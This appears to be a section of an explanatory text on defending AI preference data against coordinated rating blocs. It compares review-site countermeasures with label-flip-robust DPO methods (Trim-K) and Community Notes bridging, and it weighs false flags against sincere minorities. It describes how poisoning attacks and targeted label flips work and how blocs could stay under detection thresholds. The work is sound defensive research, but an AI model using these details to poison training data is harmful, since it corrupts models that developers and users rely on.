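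## Filters and robust aggregation, and what they cost

Volunteers can only add ratings, but a platform or an AI developer can also refuse them, leave them out of the calculation or give them less weight. Review sites have done all three for years, and most of their methods have some equivalent for preference data.

### Proof of purchase

Since 2019, Rotten Tomatoes has checked whether people who rate a new film bought a ticket. According to its article *We’re introducing Verified Ratings and Reviews*, raters name the company that sold them the ticket, and the site looks for their email address among that company's accounts. Matched ratings count towards the score that visitors see first. A second score, one click away, includes all ratings. Where the site cannot check ticket sales, it still shows only the score from all raters.

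Steam has a similar rule. Anyone who has played a game there can review it, but according to *User Reviews*, a Steamworks guide for developers, only reviews from people who bought the game on Steam count towards its score.

These checks keep out most non-users and make sock puppets expensive, because every extra vote requires buying another ticket or game. But people who pay for something are not a neutral sample. Rotten Tomatoes' *Melania* page, for a 2026 documentary about Melania Trump, gives a score of 99% from more than 2,500 verified ratings, while only 9% of 64 critics liked the film. CinemaBlend's *Rotten Tomatoes Speaks Out After Claims The Melania Doc's Score Was Rigged* quotes the site's denial that bots had manipulated the audience reviews. Adding the unverified ratings lowered the score significantly. The denial may well be true, since few people who dislike the Trumps would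 buy a ticket. If so, the 99% mostly measures how much the first lady's admirers enjoyed the film.

The nearest equivalent for preference data is to accept ratings only from people the developer or its vendor has checked, as NVIDIA's vendors did. A developer could also count ratings from a chatbot's users only if they have a paid subscription or several months of ordinary use. That would block ratings from 60 free accounts opened in an afternoon, but not from 60 long-standing users with a political aim. Requiring a subscription would also exclude people who cannot afford one.

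Limiting the number of votes per rater helps when a few people cast many votes. In the rent-control example, the bloc's 60 votes changed the score gap from 0.62 to −0.38. If six people had cast ten votes each, a limit of two per person would leave 12 of those votes and a gap of 0.32. If 60 people had cast one vote each, the limit would change nothing. Arena's limits on use have the same weakness, since a rigger with enough accounts can stay within them.

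### Waiting, excluding and freezing

Metacritic introduced its 36-hour wait for user reviews of new games in 2020, a few weeks after *The Last of Us Part II* came out. A spokesperson said in GameSpot's *Metacritic Will Delay User Reviews For Games* that the wait gives people time to play before they write. Metacritic denied any particular game had prompted the change, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Metacritic now delays user reviews*.

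There is little public evidence that Metacritic's 36-hour wait before users can review a new game has made scores more accurate. *The Last of Us Part II* takes 15 to 30 hours to finish, so 36 hours is barely enough once sleep is included. Someone who has already decided to give a game a zero can still do so when the wait ends.

A developer can make better use of a delay than a review site can, because no public score depends on the ratings. It can hold them back for weeks, compare them with earlier ratings on the same subjects and investigate any sudden change before training a model on them. The main drawback is that the model learns later about new subjects, where ratings may be most useful.

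Valve, which runs Steam, looks for surges in reviews. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reprints Valve's 2019 explanation of the process. A program monitors every game for unusual review activity without analyzing the cause. Staff then investigate, and if they decide that a surge is an off-topic review bomb, they remove every review in that period from the score. The reviews stay on the page, and users can change a setting to count them again.

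When Valve ran its detection program on Steam's entire history, only a small number of the surges it found were off-topic review bombs. The human check matters because removing every surge automatically would have hidden many legitimate surges of reviews. Valve acted on 44 review bombs in 2019, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020).

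Honest reviews from the same period also drop out of the score, which Valve accepts because its staff cannot read every review. About 43% of the reviews in Ribeiro's 89 episodes were positive, so excluding those periods removed roughly 126,000 positive reviews along with 167,000 negative ones.

According to Steamworks, review surges subside after a few days, and Valve has seen no correlation between review bombs and purchases. But Steam is less likely to feature a game whose score drops below 40%, so a review bomb could still reduce how many people see it. Preference data do not recover on their own, because any ratings a developer keeps from a bad week count every time it trains on them.

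The equivalent for preference data is to count ratings by subject and look for bursts. Suppose people normally rate 20 answers a day about rent control. If 60 members of a bloc each rate one answer on the same day, the count jumps to 80, which is easy to notice. If they spread their ratings over 30 days, the monthly total rises from about 600 to 660. Even if people rate independently, chance alone would produce a rise that large in slightly under 1% of subjects. A developer tracking thousands of subjects would see dozens of false alarms a month. A new housing law would also cause a much bigger rise than the bloc.

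When a business suddenly attracts attention, Yelp may temporarily stop accepting reviews on its page and display an alert. In 2025 Yelp placed more than 1,450 such alerts on American business pages, 58% more than the year before, and removed over 80,000 reviews. Three quarters of the incidents came from viral social media posts. For 2024, Yelp reported that alerts over political incidents had nearly doubled and that it had removed more than 14,700 reviews connected with them.

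These figures show how much Yelp removed, but not how often it was right. Its removal of supportive reviews of Pi Pizzeria suggests the mistakes can be serious. A developer could likewise stop collecting ratings on a subject while it is in the news, but it would then lose ratings from tenants who had just read the new law, when the model's answers were most likely to be out of date.

### Training that tolerates flipped labels

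A developer can also train on suspect data in a way that limits the harm from false labels. The median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues limits the harm from whole raters, with some loss of quality. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a method for individual labels in DPO.

The assumed attacker can flip up to $K$ labels of their choice in a dataset of $N$ pairs and may know exactly how the defence works. The developer knows an upper limit for $K$ but not which labels are false, and has no trusted data for comparison.

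The defence builds on the team's earlier proof that, in a simplified model, flipping a comparison's label changes its influence on training by a fixed amount. That amount depends on how much the two answers' features differ and is the same whichever answer won, so the developer can calculate how much damage flipping each pair could do without knowing whether anyone has flipped it.

The first version, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs where a flipped label could do the most damage and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version is designed to identify the false labels. In the main test of Soft-Trim-K, with a $K$ of 48,000, the most sensitive pair had a weight of 0.09, the pair ranked 28,001st had 0.37, and the weights rose to almost 1 at the end of the 48,000.

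The guarantee compares training on the attacked data, with the defence, to ordinary DPO on clean data. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the possible effects of a flip, from largest to smallest, and let $\delta$ be the largest one left after trimming. For Trim-K, the average push on the model then differs from the clean one by at most

$$\frac{K\delta + (s_1 + \dots + s_K)}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first term covers the harm from discarding good data, and the second covers flips among the pairs that remain. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, $K$ is 50, the 50 removed effects average 1.5, and $\delta$ is 1. The limit is 0.125 + 0.053, or about 0.18.

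Ordinary, undefended DPO has a lower limit in the same example. Flipping 50 labels can change its average push by at most 75/1,000, or 0.075, so the formula alone is no reason to trim. Trimming lowers the worst case only if the removed pairs would have taught the model roughly the same things as the rest, so that losing them does little harm. The real limit is then close to the second term, 0.053. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rank the methods.

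They also derive a limit on how far the finished model can move, but this limit can be very loose. They tested versions with an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model to tighten it. The penalty reduces the effect of false labels, but also makes the model learn less from honest ones.

For the main test, they used 160,000 pairs from SHP, the Reddit dataset, and flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. They measured the distance between each trained model's preferences among 100 possible answers and those of a model trained on clean labels. In the targeted attack, they chose flips to push the model in the opposite direction from the honest labels.

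| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips with the largest effects | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

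Earlier robust methods mostly dealt with random errors or shifts in the data. The one in the last row, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published in 2024, did best against random flips and worst against targeted ones.

A political bloc would choose its targets, so the last column is the most relevant. Trim-K alone did worse than no defence because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. Adding the penalty reduced the distance to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130.

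In the column without flips, the developer knew the data were clean and set $K$ to 0. When the researchers instead set $K$ to 48,000 on clean data, Trim-K ended up at 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K at 0.007. Choosing $K$ is difficult in practice. In another test, the researchers picked the $K$ that brought the model closest to one trained on clean labels, which a real developer would not have. The guarantee requires $K$ to be at least as large as the true number of flips, but only 15 of their 36 choices were.

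Against small attacks, the defence can do more harm than the attack. In tests on three datasets with 5% of the labels flipped, the versions with the penalty ended up at least twice as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO. They ended up closer to it than ordinary DPO when 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped, but the bloc's share in the earlier example was only 0.06%. The distances are also averages over many subjects, so a strong slant on rent control alone would barely change them.

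The assumption about flips doesn't fit every bloc either. A paid annotator who prefers answer A but chooses B has flipped a label, but 60 sincere opponents of rent control recruited by a forum have not, so the method treats their votes as clean data. The guarantee also applies only to the simplified model. In a preliminary test on a small neural network, Trim-K with the penalty again did somewhat better than the penalty alone, but real language models are much larger.

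### Agreement across opposed camps

A developer could instead favour answers that get good ratings from people who usually disagree. The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes about misleading posts and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Facebook and TikTok use the same core algorithm. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give its formula for predicting a rating:

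$$\text{rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is how favourably people rate notes in general, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion that the program works out from the ratings. X's basic rule is to publish a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous ($i_u$ is 0), and the two camps sit at +1 and −1 on the scale. Ninety people from the first camp rate a note 1, and ten from the second rate it 0. The mean is 0.9, but the formula fits these ratings when $i_n$ is 0.3 and $f_n$ is 0.5, so X would not publish the note. If the first camp had 900 raters instead of 90, $i_n$ and $f_n$ would stay the same. A note that averaged 0.8 in each camp would have an $i_n$ of 0.6 and an $f_n$ of 0, and X would publish it.

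A developer could apply the same idea to a reward model and train the language model only on the part of the score that the camps share. Extra votes from one camp would then mostly show which side an answer is on, rather than raise its score. But like the median method, this would require many ratings from each person, because the developer would have to work out where each one stands.

Truong and colleagues tested how well the algorithm resists manipulation by running X's published code on simulated raters and notes, so that they knew which notes were truly helpful. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the program left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. In larger simulations, where most people rated only a few notes, as on X, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished, even though every rater was honest.

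Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who marked down any note that seemed helpful enough to publish. The program normally excludes people whose ratings often conflict with its final decisions, and this worked well while bad raters were rare. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they had changed the decisions so much, without coordinating, that the program no longer flagged them as outliers and published no helpful notes. The researchers also found that 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice.

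A bloc might therefore be able to stop a balanced answer about rent control from qualifying. It is less clear whether it could get its own answer accepted, because the simulated raters only marked notes down. To do that, its members would in principle need support from the other camp, or would have to pose as part of it by rating other subjects the way it does.

Agreement is also slow and rare. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published only 8.3% of proposed notes between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. A developer using a similar rule might get no usable label for most contested questions. The rule could also penalise accurate answers, since one that reports a well-established finding about rents would fail if one camp refused to accept it.

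### Sixty in a bloc and 300 who mean it

Every filter risks flagging sincere people who rate the same way as a bloc. Suppose 1,000 honest people compare the two rent-control answers, and 700 choose A while 300 choose B, the answer against rent control. A bloc of 60 also chooses B. The developer's filter catches 90% of the bloc but wrongly flags 10% of the honest minority.

Of the 84 people the filter removes, 54 are members of the bloc and 30, more than a third, are sincere raters. The table compares this filter with two alternatives, assuming that none of them flags anyone who chose A. The cautious filter catches only half of the bloc but wrongly flags 1% of the minority.

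| Treatment | Votes for B | Share for B | Sincere raters affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters only | 300 | 30.0% | 0 |
| Bloc present, no filter | 360 | 34.0% | 0 |
| Filter removes 84 people | 276 | 28.3% | 30 removed |
| Cautious filter removes 33 people | 327 | 31.8% | 3 removed |
| The 84 people count half | 318 | 31.2% | 30 at half weight |

Without a filter, B's share is 4.0 percentage points too high. The first filter reduces the error, leaving the share 1.7 points too low. The cautious filter leaves it too high by about the same amount, but removes only three sincere raters instead of 30. The two filters are nearly equivalent in their effect on the average, so the cautious one is clearly better if it also matters who loses their vote.

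Half weight comes closest here, but only because of the numbers chosen. The developer would have to know the bloc's size to restore exactly 30%.

With a smaller bloc, the filter can do more harm than good. If the bloc had only 20 members, B's share would be 31.4% without the filter and 28.0% with it. The filter breaks even at a bloc of about 29. If there were no bloc, it would still flag 30 sincere people as suspicious and remove them.

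The developer sees only the 84 flagged raters and doesn't know how many belong to a bloc. There would also be 84 flagged raters if 840 sincere people had chosen B and there were no bloc. Human reviewers, including a jury like the one Cantone and colleagues propose, would have much the same difficulty unless they had other evidence, such as shared instructions on a forum or accounts opened on the same day.

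These errors also fall on one side of the dispute. A filter that flags people who vote like the bloc will wrongly flag sincere people who agree with the bloc, whereas careless raters may be spread across both answers. If the developer discards all of a flagged person's ratings, the minority also loses influence on subjects unrelated to rent control.

### Dissent and the purpose of a score

Wirzburger objects that measures against review bombing suppress dissent. He argues that platforms treat protest as misbehaviour when it gets in the way of shopping, and that vague terms like "off-topic" let them decide which complaints count. In 2021, for example, Google removed about 100,000 reviews of the trading app Robinhood that protested against the app's intervention in a wave of share trading driven by Reddit users.

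Valve answers, in a statement that Shacknews reprinted, that the score should predict whether a future buyer will be happy with the game. It treats complaints about copy protection and changed licence terms as off-topic because it thinks the typical player cares less about them. It leaves the reviews up because it believes that players who do care will often look further before buying.

This is a reasonable defence of changing the number while keeping the text, but a weaker defence of letting Valve decide when to do so. Valve makes its own judgement about the typical player, and its guide for developers describes opinions about a game's business practices as valid feedback. However, Valve has used the policy even when it had no obvious commercial reason to. In 2019 it excluded a wave of *Borderlands 2* reviews protesting that the next game in the series would first be sold only through a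 rival shop.

Both arguments are weaker when the ratings are training data. A thumbs down on a chatbot's answer normally reaches only the developer, so dropping it doesn't remove a protest from public view, and the person can still criticise the company elsewhere. The platforms' answer is weaker because nobody looks up a reward model's scores before buying something. Steam's users can also read the excluded reviews and count them if they choose, whereas people whose ratings a developer drops will probably never find out.

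Raters whose labels are dropped lose influence over the answers that other people will read. In that respect a label is more like a vote than a review. This makes the case for excluding strategic raters stronger than on a review site, because the developer asked which answer was better, these raters deliberately reported something else, and dropping their labels removes no public message.

The case for excluding sincere raters is weaker. The filter discards their ratings because they agree with a bloc's, which removes the only effect those ratings could have had. Wirzburger's objection still holds for these raters, though as a complaint about representation rather than censorship. His call for clear rules also applies here. A developer could publish which subjects it filters and how many ratings it drops without identifying anyone. It would have to keep the exact thresholds secret, or blocs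 would stay just below them.

The number of raters shouldn't decide some questions. If answer B misreports what a study found about rents, it is wrong whether 60 people chose it or 360, and the developer can check the study without investigating the raters. Filters matter more on questions with no such fact to check, such as how much space an answer should give to each side. To tell whether a filter has made the model better or worse on those questions, the developer first has to decide how much influence a 30% minority should have.
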